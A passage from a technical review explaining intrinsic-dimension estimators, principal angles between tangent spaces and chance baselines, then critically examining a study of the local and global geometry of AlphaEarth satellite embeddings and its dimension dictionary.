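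d̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(rₖ/rⱼ) ]⁻¹, for j = 1, …, k − 1,

where rⱼ is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Suppose the five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The four logarithms add up to 1.38, so the estimate is 4/1.38 = 2.9. Levina and Bickel show that dividing the sum by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes a bias towards high values, and this lowers the estimate to 2.2. The correction is only about 1% with 100 neighbours. Rahman and colleagues used the version with k − 1, including for neighbourhoods as small as five points.

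Individual estimates also vary a good deal by chance. For a true dimension d and k neighbours, their standard deviation is about d/√(k − 3). If the true dimension is 10, this is 2.4 with 20 neighbours and 1.0 with 100. A map of local dimension would therefore show some regions as simpler than others even if the dimension were the same everywhere.

The formula assumes that points have roughly constant density within the neighbourhood. In simulations, Levina and Bickel found that it overestimated the dimension for very small k and underestimated it for large k. The underestimation was worse in higher dimensions and smaller with more data. A high-dimensional ball has most of its volume near its surface (65% of a ten-dimensional ball lies in the outer tenth of its radius), so sampling the region near the centre takes a huge number of points. Points at the edge of a dataset also lack neighbours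 on one side, but removing them did not help much.

Estimators often underestimate dimension, but Binnie and colleagues found that they often overestimated it for one family of curved sets, the rotations of a space. So there is no standard correction to apply to an embedding dataset.

The method of averaging local estimates also affects the result. For example, local estimates of 5 and 20 have an ordinary mean of 12.5 and a harmonic mean of 8. Binnie and colleagues credit MacKay and Ghahramani with recommending the harmonic mean, which follows from treating all the local measurements as independent evidence about a single dimension. If the dimension really varies across the dataset, neither mean describes all regions.

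Unlike the participation ratio, the distance-based estimate barely changes when a flat cloud becomes longer and thinner. Levina and Bickel tested this on a five-dimensional cloud by increasing the correlation between its coordinates. At a correlation of 0.5, the participation ratio is 2.5, but their estimate stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. *Measure Before You Look* likewise found that the participation ratio responds to the overall spread of variance, while local dimension responds to regions of mixed density.

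Estimates from real images can be hard to interpret. For a video of a hand turning along a one-dimensional path, the estimate was 3.1. Levina and Bickel considered this reasonable because representing the poses takes several basic images. That explains why the path bends through several dimensions, but the path itself is still one-dimensional. The estimate may instead be high because of noise or the small sample of 481 frames.

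Other distance-based methods use the same principle. TwoNN uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, half of all points should have a second neighbour more than 2^(1/d) times as far away as the first, which is 1.41 times in two dimensions but only 1.07 times in ten. Such small neighbourhoods avoid curvature but make the method sensitive to noise, so a variant called GRIDE uses more distant neighbours. An older method counts the pairs of points within a given distance and measures how fast that count grows as the distance increases. On the hand video, it estimated a dimension of 3.9 or 19.7, depending on the range of distances used.

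### Angles between tangent spaces

Comparing two d-dimensional tangent spaces requires d angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of matrices A and B form orthonormal bases for the two spaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

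A floor and a wall share only the direction along their common edge, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees.

The smallest principal angle between two regions' tangent spaces shows whether they share any direction, and the largest shows whether one has a direction the other lacks. The mean measures their overall overlap. If two ten-dimensional tangent spaces share nine directions and their remaining directions are perpendicular, the smallest angle is 0 degrees, the largest is 90 and the mean is 9. Reporting only the largest would make these nearly identical spaces seem unrelated.

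Papers combine the angles into a single score in different ways. Kaslovsky and Meyer use a measure based on the sum of squared sines, and Kohli and colleagues sum 1 − cos θ over the angles. Tyagi and colleagues multiply the cosines and convert the product back into an angle. In the example with nine shared directions, the product is zero, so their score is 90 degrees. Ten angles of 20 degrees give a score of 57 degrees. Their score is useful for proving that an estimate is accurate in every direction, but it can exaggerate how much a typical direction has turned.

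Comparing only the first axis of each neighbourhood is even riskier. If the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in the data can rotate the first axis by 90 degrees without moving the plane of the first two axes. Similarly, if the tenth and eleventh eigenvalues are nearly equal, a ten-dimensional estimate will include one of their two directions more or less at random.

### What chance alone produces

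Judging whether two directions are related requires knowing how closely unrelated directions align. If the first direction is the first coordinate axis and the second is a random unit vector u in m dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is u₁. Since u₁² + … + uₘ² = 1 and all m coordinates have the same distribution, the average of u₁² is 1/m. The root mean square of the cosine is therefore exactly 1/√m.

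The mean of |cos θ| is lower. In many dimensions, u₁ has nearly a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m, and the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. This gives

mean |cos θ| ≈ √(2/(πm)).

For random pairs in 64 dimensions, the root mean square of cos θ is 0.125 and the mean of |cos θ| is 0.100. Rahman and colleagues print the formula for the mean but give its value as 0.125. Individual pairs vary widely, and about 11% have |cos θ| above 0.2. The formula for the mean is a poor approximation in a plane, where it gives 0.56 instead of the exact 0.64 found earlier for the circle.

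Two random subspaces with d dimensions each have an average squared cosine of d/m over their principal angles, which gives the 16% overlap mentioned earlier for ten dimensions out of 64. The individual angles differ greatly. Random-matrix theory predicts that in large spaces the squared cosines spread between 0 and 4(d/m)(1 − d/m). In this case the upper limit is 0.53, or an angle of 43 degrees. With only ten angles, the smallest usually falls somewhat short of that limit, so typical values are:

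| Angle between random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space | Typical value |
|---|---|
| Smallest | about 48° |
| Mean | about 70° |
| Largest | about 88° |

A statement that tangent spaces are "more than 60 degrees apart" means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to the largest, mean or smallest angle between them. For unrelated subspaces of this size, the largest and mean angles almost always exceed 60 degrees, and the smallest almost never does.

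The overlap expected by chance also depends on how many directions the researcher keeps. Keeping 20 instead of 10 doubles it. If the researcher keeps 40 directions out of 64, any two subspaces must share at least 16, because 40 + 40 exceeds 64 by 16.

These values assume that all directions in the space are equally likely. If embeddings vary mostly within a few dimensions, unrelated directions will align more closely. Two random directions in the same 16-dimensional subspace have a mean |cos θ| of 0.20, twice the value for the full 64 dimensions.

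### Neighbourhoods that mix flat pieces

Local PCA assumes that all the neighbours lie on one smooth piece of the manifold. This assumption often fails on the stratified sets that sparse dictionaries produce.

Consider a neighbourhood in the corner between a floor and a wall, with half its points on each. The points extend 1 unit in both directions along the edge, and 1 unit away from it across the floor or up the wall. The eigenvalues are 0.333, 0.167 and 0.042. A rule that keeps 90% of the variance selects two directions, one along the edge and the other sloping diagonally between the floor and the wall. The estimated tangent plane is therefore tilted 45 degrees from both surfaces. A 95% rule keeps all three directions, although each surface has only two.

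The distance-based estimate is more robust here. Around a point on the edge, the neighbourhood consists of two half-discs, so the number of points within distance r still grows as r² and the estimate stays close to 2. If local PCA gives a different dimension, the neighbourhood may be mixed.

Mixing can also make an abrupt change in direction look gradual. As a neighbourhood moves from the floor to the wall, the estimated plane tilts smoothly, although the true tangent space jumps by 90 degrees. Smooth turning would normally be evidence against a dictionary of flat pieces, so mixing needs to be ruled out as its cause. One way is to repeat the estimate with a smaller neighbourhood. If mixing is the cause, the zone of gradual tilting should shrink too, whereas real curvature should produce the same rate of turning at both sizes.

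In many dimensions, there may be no unmixed neighbourhoods. The example with 200 atoms had 2.2 × 10¹⁶ possible supports. If all are equally likely, a dataset of ten million points will almost certainly contain no two points with the same support. Every neighbourhood then mixes different flat pieces, and local PCA cannot recover the tangent space of any of them, even though the dictionary is exactly right. Real data should be less extreme because some combinations of features are much more common than others.

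### Null comparisons

Formulas for random directions do not account for the number of neighbours, uneven variance or the rule for keeping axes. A study can account for these by running its whole procedure on data without the effect of interest.

The natural baseline for measuring curvature is a flat simulated cloud with as many points as the real dataset and the same overall covariance. If the real embeddings have length 1, the simulated ones should too, because the sphere is curved. This baseline is needed because local and global axes can disagree even in flat data. In the ellipsoid with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the points in a small enough ball are spread almost evenly in all three directions. The first local axis is therefore arbitrary, and its mean |cos θ| with the ellipsoid's long axis is only 0.5, the chance value in three dimensions.

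A researcher can measure sampling error by randomly dividing each point's neighbours into two halves, estimating a tangent space from each, and computing the angles between the two spaces. Suppose the data lie near a flat ten-dimensional sheet in 64 dimensions, with ten times as much variance in each direction along the sheet as in each of the other 54. With 50 points in each half, the expected squared sine of a typical angle between the two estimates is about 0.25, which corresponds to 30 degrees. An angle of 30 degrees between the tangent spaces of neighbouring regions, each estimated from 50 points, would therefore not be evidence of rotation.

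Replacing each point's neighbours with random points from the whole dataset turns local PCA into a noisy version of global PCA. This shows how well local and global axes would align if location made no difference. Binnie and colleagues describe a test for deciding how many axes to keep. It shuffles each coordinate separately among the neighbours, which preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. Researchers then keep only the axes whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the shuffled data. The test can miss real directions that run along a coordinate axis, because shuffling leaves the variance along them unchanged.

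Finally, one can compare tangent spaces at adjacent points with tangent spaces at points paired at random. If tangent spaces turn gradually, the adjacent pairs should be more alike. If tangent spaces differ as much within adjacent pairs as within random ones, either the estimates are mostly noise or the geometry changes over distances shorter than the spacing between the points.

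## The AlphaEarth study: local and global structure in satellite embeddings

In *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, Rahman (2026) compared AlphaEarth's embeddings with 26 environmental variables across the continental United States. This comparison produced a dimension dictionary, a table that lists the variables most closely associated with each of the 64 coordinates. A question-answering system used the dictionary to turn embeddings into descriptions of places. Rahman and colleagues later studied the geometry of the embeddings and asked whether one such table could be right everywhere.

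### Naming the 64 coordinates

Despite Google's warning against interpreting the coordinates one at a time, Rahman looked for individual meanings, using three methods:

- Rank correlation measures how consistently a coordinate rises or falls with a variable, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- A random forest predicts a variable by averaging many decision trees. Rahman trained one for each variable on all 64 coordinates, then shuffled the coordinates one at a time to see which ones the predictions depended on.
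- A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, predicted all 26 variables together. Rahman measured how strongly each prediction responded to small changes in each coordinate.

Together, the coordinates carry a great deal of environmental information. The Transformer explained more than 90% of the variance (R² above 0.90) in 14 of the 26 variables, and the random forests did so in 12. Both methods predicted air temperature and dew point very well. The forests did worst on the compass direction of slopes (R² of 0.30) and on how much land drains through a point (0.15).

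The Transformer's predictions were almost as accurate in places left out of its training. When Rahman divided the map into blocks of 2 by 2 degrees, roughly 200 km across, and held some out for testing, R² fell by only 0.017 on average. Most test blocks probably bordered training blocks, which makes this easier than predicting for an entirely new region. The result still suggests that one formula, though a very complicated one, can predict most of these variables from the embeddings across the country.

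Single coordinates are harder to match to a property. Of the 64 coordinates, 34 had a rank correlation stronger than 0.5 with at least one variable, but only six had one stronger than 0.7. The clearest case is A57, which has a correlation of 0.78 with annual precipitation, but its correlations with leaf area (0.76), dew point (0.74) and elevation (−0.70) are nearly as strong. Wet places in the United States tend to be low-lying, leafy and humid, so we can't tell from these correlations which property A57 tracks, or whether it tracks just one.

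The three methods often identified different main variables for the same coordinate. Rank correlation and the random forests matched on 11 of the 64 coordinates, and all three methods matched on none. Rahman attributes this to the methods capturing different aspects of the data. That is plausible, but a table that translates coordinates into words needs one good name for each, and these results don't provide it. The question-answering system used only the 34 coordinates with a correlation above 0.5.

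Results from other data also make the coordinates harder to name. In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026), a study of agricultural mapping, A49 correlated most closely with NDVI, a common measure of green vegetation. Rahman's dictionary associates greenness mainly with A48. Both results can be right, since the studies used different samples and satellite measurements, but if so, the best name for a coordinate depends on the sample.

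It also depends on which candidate names the researcher considers. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) sorts the coordinates by their links with land-cover classes and calls those linked to only one class specialists. Van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, compared AlphaEarth's coordinates with land cover and elevation at 100 sites in the United Kingdom. They found one that is high over water and at the northern edges of woodland, and low at the southern edges. It may track something closer to brightness, since water and the shaded side of a wood both look dark from above. Brightness was not among the candidates, and without it the coordinate looks like a mixture of unrelated meanings.

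Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, found a related difficulty in Tessera, another global set of satellite embeddings, which has 128 coordinates. On a map tile in Iowa, 93% of the pixels with the lowest 2% of values on one coordinate were corn, while 68% of those with the highest 2% were developed land. A coordinate can have different land cover at its two ends and still have one meaning, as elevation does, but calling this one "corn" or "buildings" would be misleading.

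### How the study measured the geometry

The geometry study uses about 12.1 million embeddings, from about 1.73 million places in each year from 2017 to 2023. The places lie about 2.75 km apart on a grid. Rahman extracted the embeddings at a scale of 1 km instead of AlphaEarth's 10 metres, which probably removes much of the difference between neighbouring fields, or between a road and the land beside it.

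Rahman and colleagues ran PCA on the whole collection to find its global axes. They also ran local PCA on 100 neighbours of each of 10,000 locations. They compared the first local axis at each location with the first global axis, and each location's tangent space with that of an adjacent location. If the 10,000 locations were spread evenly over the country, they would be just under 30 km apart, far enough for one to be in the mountains and the next on a plain.

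The AlphaEarth study measured local dimension with Levina and Bickel's distance-based formula. It also fitted linear formulas that predict rainfall, temperature, vegetation and elevation from an embedding, and tested whether moving an embedding along the resulting directions changed these properties.

### The global axes

The participation ratio of the whole collection is 13.3, out of a possible 64. The first axis accounts for 17.6% of the variance and broadly separates dry places with little vegetation from wet, green ones. The second accounts for 11.5% and follows temperature.

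These descriptions rely on the dimension dictionary. For example, the coordinates that contribute most to the first axis include A57 and A48, which Rahman had linked to precipitation and vegetation. Even at the national scale, the first axis captures less than a fifth of the variance, and the 62 axes after the second account for 71%.

Only 47 of the 2,016 pairs of coordinates have a correlation stronger than 0.5, so most coordinates are not near-copies of each other. Rahman and colleagues also tried to sort the coordinates into groups that vary together, but they found the groups poorly separated and describe the coordinates as a continuum.

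### The number of local directions

The mean local dimension was 10.4 using 20 neighbours (with a spread of ±3.6) and 9.3 using 100. It was highest along mountain fronts and at boundaries between ecosystem types, and lowest on the Great Plains. Places above 2,000 metres had a somewhat higher dimension than lowlands. This pattern makes sense, since nearby places can differ in more ways where the land is more varied.

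Some of the spread is due to chance. With 20 neighbours, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the 3.6 is a standard deviation across locations, sampling noise accounts for about half of the variance, and the real variation between locations would have a standard deviation of about 2.6.

The mean participation ratio of the neighbourhoods was 10.0, compared with 13.3 for the whole collection. Rahman and colleagues conclude that neighbourhoods are simpler than the whole space. This is probably true, but the small samples of 100 points exaggerate the difference. Even if each neighbourhood had the same covariance as the whole collection, a sample of that size would typically give a participation ratio of about 11.6, which accounts for about half of the gap.

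Rahman and colleagues also divide the mean local dimension by the global participation ratio, which gives 10.4/13.3 = 0.78. They expected a flat space to give a ratio near 1, so they consider the lower value evidence of curvature. However, the earlier example with ten active atoms out of 200 gives a far lower ratio, even though all its pieces are flat.

### Dimensions of other Earth embeddings

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (Rao, Rußwurm et al., 2025) estimated the dimension of many geographic embeddings, including AlphaEarth's. It used four estimators, three based on distances to the 20 nearest neighbours and one, FisherS, based on angles. FisherS rescales the data so that all retained axes have equal variance, then counts how often two vectors point in similar directions. Such pairs become rarer as the dimension rises.

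| Embedding | Length of vector | Distance-based estimates | FisherS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 7.8–9.5 | 4.7 |
| CROMA (satellite images) | 768 | 17.0–20.3 | 9.8 |
| DOFA (satellite images) | 768 | 13.8–16.2 | 3.3 |
| GeoCLIP (location only) | 512 | 11.2–13.0 | 7.7 |
| SatCLIP-L40 (location only) | 256 | 2.0–2.4 | 8.1 |

The estimators even rank the models differently. SatCLIP-L40 has the lowest dimension in the table by the distance-based methods and the second highest by FisherS.

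Rao and colleagues estimated AlphaEarth's intrinsic dimension at 7.8, while the later study estimated it at 10.4, although both used Levina and Bickel's formula with 20 neighbours. Averaging explains part of the difference. Rao and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which would lower 10.4 to roughly 9.3 if the estimates vary as much as Rahman and colleagues report. Rao and colleagues also sampled about 100,000 places around the world, while the later study used 12.1 million embeddings from one country, and the formula tends to underestimate dimension more when data are sparse.

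Rahman and colleagues compare their estimate of AlphaEarth's dimension with the range of 2 to 10 that Rao and colleagues give for embeddings computed from location alone, and suggest that AlphaEarth's is unusually high for a vector of 64 coordinates. But vector length is a design choice, and when Rao and colleagues lengthened SatCLIP's vectors, the estimated dimension stayed relatively stable. The ratio of dimension to length may therefore reflect the chosen length more than the embeddings' content.

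The GeoCLIP result shows that these dimension estimates can depend on the spacing of the sampled points. GeoCLIP's input is only a latitude and a longitude, so its embeddings form a surface with at most two dimensions. The estimates of 11 to 13 must therefore come from folds in this surface that are small compared with the distance between sampled points. AlphaEarth's input is imagery, so its true dimension can be higher than two. But an estimate of 10 still describes variation at the spacing of the sample, and a finer grid could give a different number.

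Maps of local dimension can also reflect a model's training data and design. GeoCLIP's local dimension is highest in the United States and western Europe, where many of its training photographs were taken. CSP's map has a grid pattern because its location encoding repeats at regular intervals. AlphaEarth's map follows mountains and ecosystems, so its variation more plausibly reflects the land itself, though uneven satellite coverage could contribute.

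The global numbers depend on how varied the chosen area is. Van der Plas and colleagues computed AlphaEarth's participation ratio for up to 165 sites in the United Kingdom, each 1.28 km across. The ratio rose as they included more sites and levelled off below 10. A larger and more varied country should have a higher value, as the United States does.

The embeddings do not seem to fill the available space even when the sample covers the whole planet. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes the worldwide distribution as close to uniform on the sphere, because AlphaEarth's training spreads embeddings out. A uniform distribution would have a participation ratio of 64 and a local dimension of 63. Rao and colleagues obtained values below 10 from a worldwide sample, which are hard to reconcile with uniformity even allowing for underestimation. The embeddings may point in many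 directions and roughly cancel when averaged, while still occupying a small part of the sphere.

### Where the local axes turn

At a typical location, the direction in which nearby embeddings vary most is only weakly aligned with the national moisture and vegetation axis. The mean |cos θ| between the two was 0.169, or an angle of about 80 degrees. This is about 1.7 times the correct random baseline of 0.100, though Rahman and colleagues used a baseline of 0.125 and called the result barely above it.

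The tangent spaces also differ from place to place. At 84% of the locations, the angle between the tangent space and that of an adjacent location was more than 60 degrees. The mean angle between unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces is about 70 degrees.

Both measures vary by region. The few places where the local axis aligns well with the global one are mostly on the Great Plains and in parts of the Southeast. The tangent spaces turn most in the mountainous West, where temperature, rainfall and vegetation can change greatly over short distances. Where tangent angles are large, the local axis also tends to align poorly with the global one.

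Rahman and colleagues then used the dictionary to describe what varies locally. Coordinates that it links to temperature dominated at 36% of locations, vegetation at 23%, hydrology at 12% and soil at 10%. The most important coordinates also changed by region:

- On the Great Plains, they were A59, A15 and A27, which the dictionary links to temperature.
- In the Pacific Northwest, they were A48, A18 and A11, which it links to vegetation.
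- In the Mountain West, they were A33, A18 and A14, with links to soil, water and terrain.

A18, associated with evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants release into the air), was among the most important coordinates in five of the six regions. These descriptions assume that the national labels still apply locally, which is in doubt. Rahman and colleagues caution that groups of coordinates carry information together, so calling A59 a temperature coordinate does not mean that it encodes temperature by itself.

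The local axes are only slightly closer to the global one in larger neighbourhoods. The mean alignment rises from 0.150 with 20 neighbours to 0.210 with 2,000, and does not exceed 0.3 anywhere. The main source of variation also shifts from terrain and soil in small neighbourhoods to temperature and climate in larger ones.

Even the largest neighbourhoods are small compared with the country. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 100 neighbours span about 25 to 50 km. At the same density, 2,000 would span about 110 to 220 km, while the continental United States is more than 4,000 km wide. It is therefore unsurprising that the local axes had not yet converged on the national ones.

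### Directions for rainfall, temperature and elevation

Local axes can rotate even if the direction for rainfall stays the same, so Rahman and colleagues tested concept directions separately, using ridge regression. This method fits a linear formula that predicts a concept from the 64 coordinates while penalising large coefficients. The coefficients give the concept's direction.

Fitted to the whole country, the formulas worked well, with R² ranging from 0.84 for precipitation to 0.98 for elevation. But the directions fitted to small neighbourhoods were very different from the national ones:

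| Property | Cosine between local and global directions | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 | 82° |
| Temperature | 0.21 | 78° |
| EVI, a measure of green vegetation | 0.28 | 74° |
| Elevation | 0.36 | 69° |
| Random directions | 0.10 | 84° |

This evidence that the space is curved is less independent than Rahman and colleagues consider it to be, because ridge regression favours directions in which the local data vary, as in the earlier circle example.

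The local formulas fitted precipitation even better than the national formula did, with a median R² of 0.93. The smoothness of the rainfall data is a better explanation than the one Rahman and colleagues suggest, that the task is easier because rainfall varies little within 25 to 50 km. The data have a resolution of 4 km, coarser than the sampling grid, and rainfall may rise fairly steadily in one direction across a neighbourhood. A narrow range alone should make a high R² harder to reach, because R² compares the errors with the variance in the same neighbourhood.

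Each local fit also estimates 64 coefficients from only 100 points. With these numbers, ordinary regression would explain about 65% of the variance of pure noise in the points used for fitting. The ridge penalty reduces this overfitting, but a local R² is informative only if it is computed on points left out of the fit. Even then, many different directions may predict almost equally well, so the exact direction is less certain than the prediction.

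### Changing a place by vector arithmetic

If rainfall had one direction with the same effect everywhere, adding that direction to the embedding of a dry place should produce the embedding of a similar but wetter place. Google's description of the embeddings as suitable for vector arithmetic encourages this expectation. Rahman and colleagues tested it in three ways:

- In the targeted shift, they moved an embedding along a direction associated with one property, looked up real embeddings near the new position, and checked whether the property had changed and the others had stayed the same.
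- In property transfer, they tried to give one place a property of another.
- In the analogy test, they applied the difference between two places to a third.

The first directions tested came from PCA, and they did badly in all three tests. Shifts along global directions changed the intended property barely more than shifts in random directions did. Local directions did somewhat better but also changed other properties substantially. The embeddings produced in the transfer and analogy tests lacked the expected properties.

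Rahman and colleagues then repeated the targeted shift with the directions from ridge regression. Although these directions predict the properties well, a shift of one standard deviation along them changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.073 for the local PCA directions. Even 0.073 is a small change, and larger shifts did not make any method precise.

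The AlphaEarth study attributes the failure to curvature, which would make a direction fitted to 100 neighbours stop working one step outside their neighbourhood. Another likely reason, which applies even in a flat space, is that a direction for reading a property can be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one coordinate is rainfall plus elevation and a second is elevation alone. Rainfall is the first coordinate minus the second, so the direction for reading it is (1, −1). But increasing rainfall at a fixed elevation moves the embedding along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) also lowers the elevation, and may produce a combination of rainfall and elevation that no real place has.

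The tests nevertheless suggest that editing AlphaEarth embeddings with a simple list of directions is unlikely to work well. They have no bearing on averaging embeddings to describe larger areas, the other operation that Google recommends.

### Finding similar places

Searching for real places with similar embeddings worked much better than constructing new embeddings. Rahman and colleagues took 10,000 locations, found the ten nearest embeddings to each, and measured how much environmental variables differed among them. The neighbours were environmentally similar across most of the country. The average spread was lowest on the Great Plains, at 0.144, and highest in the Pacific Northwest, at 0.218, where rainfall and vegetation change steeply.

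The database contains up to seven embeddings of each place, one per year. Unless the search excludes them, as many as six of the ten neighbours could be the same place in other years, with identical terrain and soil, which could make the results look better than they are.

Geometry also partly predicted which searches would be unreliable. A linear formula based on five geometric measurements explained 32% of the variation in how similar the neighbours were. The best single predictor was the average distance to the neighbours, which can be measured without knowing anything about tangent spaces. More distant neighbours tended to have a wider environmental spread, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Local dimension was the next best predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

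Giving this information to an AI agent had mixed effects. Rahman and colleagues built an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer 120 questions about American landscapes, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.79 with all tools and 3.91 without the geometric ones. Claude alone, with no access to the database, scored 3.03. In a test of 36 questions with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the geometric tools raised the score by 0.07. Both effects of the geometric tools are small enough to be noise, but access to the database clearly helped.

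### What Rahman and colleagues concluded

Rahman and colleagues conclude that "a single global dictionary cannot describe local variation", and that any system that reasons with the embeddings must allow for geometry that varies from place to place. They also call the original dimension dictionary, more mildly, "a useful but locally approximate description" of the space. They replace it with an enhanced geometric dictionary, which adds maps of each coordinate's local importance, a profile for each of the six regions and an estimate of search reliability at each location.

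Rahman and colleagues offer another reading of their results. Terrain and soil vary over short distances, while temperature and moisture vary across the continent, so local and global axes may differ because they reflect different processes. On this reading, the space need not be severely curved, and the local directions reflect local conditions that have no reason to hold elsewhere. The shift from terrain to climate in larger neighbourhoods fits this explanation well. Either way, Rahman and colleagues advise looking up real embeddings instead of constructing new ones.

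The study did not test dictionaries of atoms, so neither reading directly concerns them. Young and Keshav, however, did train sparse autoencoders on satellite embeddings. For AlphaEarth, they used 512 atoms, with at most eight active for any pixel. Across their AlphaEarth and Tessera dictionaries, the median R² for reconstructing held-out embeddings was 0.9.

Some atoms also responded to forest clearing in the Amazon. Young and Keshav used part of their AlphaEarth data to select 32 atoms that became more active after clearing, then tested them on 546 other cases, each covering the forest cleared within one map tile in one year. In 92% of cases, the atoms' response peaked in the year of the recorded clearing or the year after, compared with 32% for random groups of atoms.

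Young and Keshav trained a separate dictionary for each region, so these results do not show that one dictionary is enough for the whole world. But they did test whether atoms represent the same things in other regions. A group of atoms selected to identify winter wheat on the US Plains worked equally well in Europe, although the raw embeddings of European wheat were closer to those of other European cropland than to those of American wheat.

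## Does rotating local geometry show that a global dictionary fails?

Rahman and colleagues reject a single global dictionary because of three findings. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. The main axes of local variation differ from the global ones.
2. Tangent spaces rotate from place to place.
3. The direction for a given concept, such as rainfall, rotates too.
4. Therefore no single dictionary describes local variation.

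Each of the three premises is probably partly true, but the measurements behind them are weaker than they look. The conclusion follows from the premises only for some meanings of "dictionary".

### Local and global axes

The first premise rests on the mean |cos θ| of 0.169 between the first local axis and the first global axis. Rahman and colleagues call this "barely above" chance, but they compare it with 0.125. The correct baseline is 0.10, which they use themselves when they discuss concept directions. For random directions, |cos θ| has a standard deviation of about 0.075, so its average over even 100 independent locations would rarely exceed 0.12. The study had 10,000 locations, so the local axes are clearly related to the global one.

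The relationship is still weak. That would be evidence against common axes if a flat space predicted a strong one, but it doesn't. As in the ellipsoid described earlier, a small enough neighbourhood in a flat sheet is a nearly round ball, so its first axis is arbitrary. If the sheet has d dimensions and is much wider than the neighbourhood in all of them, the expected |cos θ| with the global axis is about √(2/(πd)). Rahman and colleagues did not make this comparison, which gives:

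| Dimensions of the flat sheet | Expected alignment with the global axis |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.22 |
| 22 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.10 |

A perfectly flat cloud with 22 dimensions would therefore produce the reported value.

A second calculation shows that two axes with clearly different global variances can have nearly equal local variances. The first two national axes account for 17.6% and 11.5% of the variance, so the first has 53% more than the second. If the cloud follows a normal distribution, and a neighbourhood weights points by a normal curve with variance s around its centre, a global variance of λ becomes a local variance of λs/(λ + s). When s is 2% of the total variance, the two local variances are 1.80% and 1.70%, a difference of about 5%. A variance estimated from 100 points has a typical error of 14%, so local PCA on that many points could not reliably identify the larger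 axis.

Real neighbourhoods seem fairly round. Their mean participation ratio is about 11 after allowing for the small samples, and their estimated dimension is 9 to 10. These two measures agree only when the variance is spread evenly.

But a flat ten-dimensional sheet should give an alignment of about 0.25, clearly higher than the observed 0.169. The global axis may lie only partly within the local directions. If neighbourhoods are round and ten-dimensional, the observed alignment means that the global axis keeps about 65% of its length when projected onto the local directions, compared with 39% for an unrelated axis. So the local directions probably do differ between places, but much less than the comparison of first axes suggests.

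### Neighbours on the map or in embedding space

All this assumes that a point's neighbours are the points with the most similar embeddings. Rahman and colleagues do not say whether they chose the neighbours for local PCA this way or took the nearest places on the map.

The study's description suggests that neighbours are the nearest places on the map rather than the most similar embeddings. At a latitude of 40 degrees, the sampled places are about 2.8 km apart from north to south and 2.1 km apart from east to west. The nearest 100 in a single year would fill a disc about 27 km across, which fits the reported span of 25 to 50 km. The 100 most similar embeddings would have no typical extent on the map, because the best matches for a wheat field might be two states away or the same field in other years. The released code should show which kind of neighbour the study used.

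If it used map neighbours, the local axes may not be tangent directions. A disc 27 km across can contain a lake, a town and irrigated fields, whose embeddings are far apart. Its first axis then runs from one kind of land to another and describes the mixture of land in the disc. A second disc, with a hill instead of a lake, would have a different first axis even if one fixed direction for water and another for elevation worked in both places. The comparison with a round ball would no longer apply either, because choosing points by map position does not equalise the variance of their embeddings.

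With map neighbours, the first premise would also be almost certain to hold. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) measured, for quantities computed from AlphaEarth embeddings, how far apart two pixels must be before the correlation between their values falls to 1/e, or about 37%. The median distance was 1,240 km for the raw coordinates, and 200 to 270 km for principal components and the components from two similar methods. Quantities like these change little across 27 km, so much of the local variation must come from other properties. This favours the milder reading that Rahman and colleagues mention, in which local and global axes differ because different processes shape the land at different scales.

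### Angles between tangent spaces

The evidence for the second premise is that tangent spaces at 84% of locations were more than 60 degrees from those at adjacent locations. Rahman and colleagues call this measure "the principal angle", but do not say which principal angle they used or how many dimensions each tangent space had. They also do not say what share would exceed 60 degrees if the tangent spaces were unrelated, or if they were identical apart from sampling error.

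Suppose each tangent space has ten directions. The largest and mean angles between unrelated tangent spaces would then almost always exceed 60 degrees. If the study used either measure, a share of 84% above 60 degrees would mean that adjacent tangent spaces are somewhat more alike than unrelated ones. If it used the smallest angle, the same share would mean that adjacent spaces differ far more than unrelated ones do, which is hard to believe.

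The largest angle can also be wide when nothing rotates. For example, PCA might keep ten principal axes from each of two samples of the same flat, round, 13-dimensional ball. All 13 directions have equal variance, so noise determines which ones PCA keeps. The two estimated spaces must share at least seven directions, so at least seven of the ten angles between them are zero. By a rough calculation, the largest angle is about 85 degrees and almost always exceeds 60, while the mean of all ten is about 20. If the study used the largest angle, its result could arise without any rotation.

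The Davis–Kahan theorem, which Tyagi and colleagues cite, explains this sensitivity. It limits how far a disturbance of the covariance matrix can turn the estimated subspace. The limit is roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. The round ball has no such gap, so even a tiny disturbance can cause a large turn.

The tangent angles are largest in the mountainous West, but this geographical pattern doesn't rule out noise, which could also be greater there. Mountain fronts have the highest local dimension, and estimated axes become less certain as more directions share the variance.

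The regional profiles are better evidence for rotation. Different coordinates matter most on the Great Plains, in the Pacific Northwest and in the Mountain West. Each profile combines many locations, which should average out most random errors. The directions in which nearby embeddings vary probably differ between regions, though the 84% figure doesn't measure by how much.

### Curvature and unit length

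Rahman and colleagues attribute the rotation to a space that is "genuinely curved". Some curvature is built in because Google publishes the embeddings as vectors of length 1, which all lie on a sphere.

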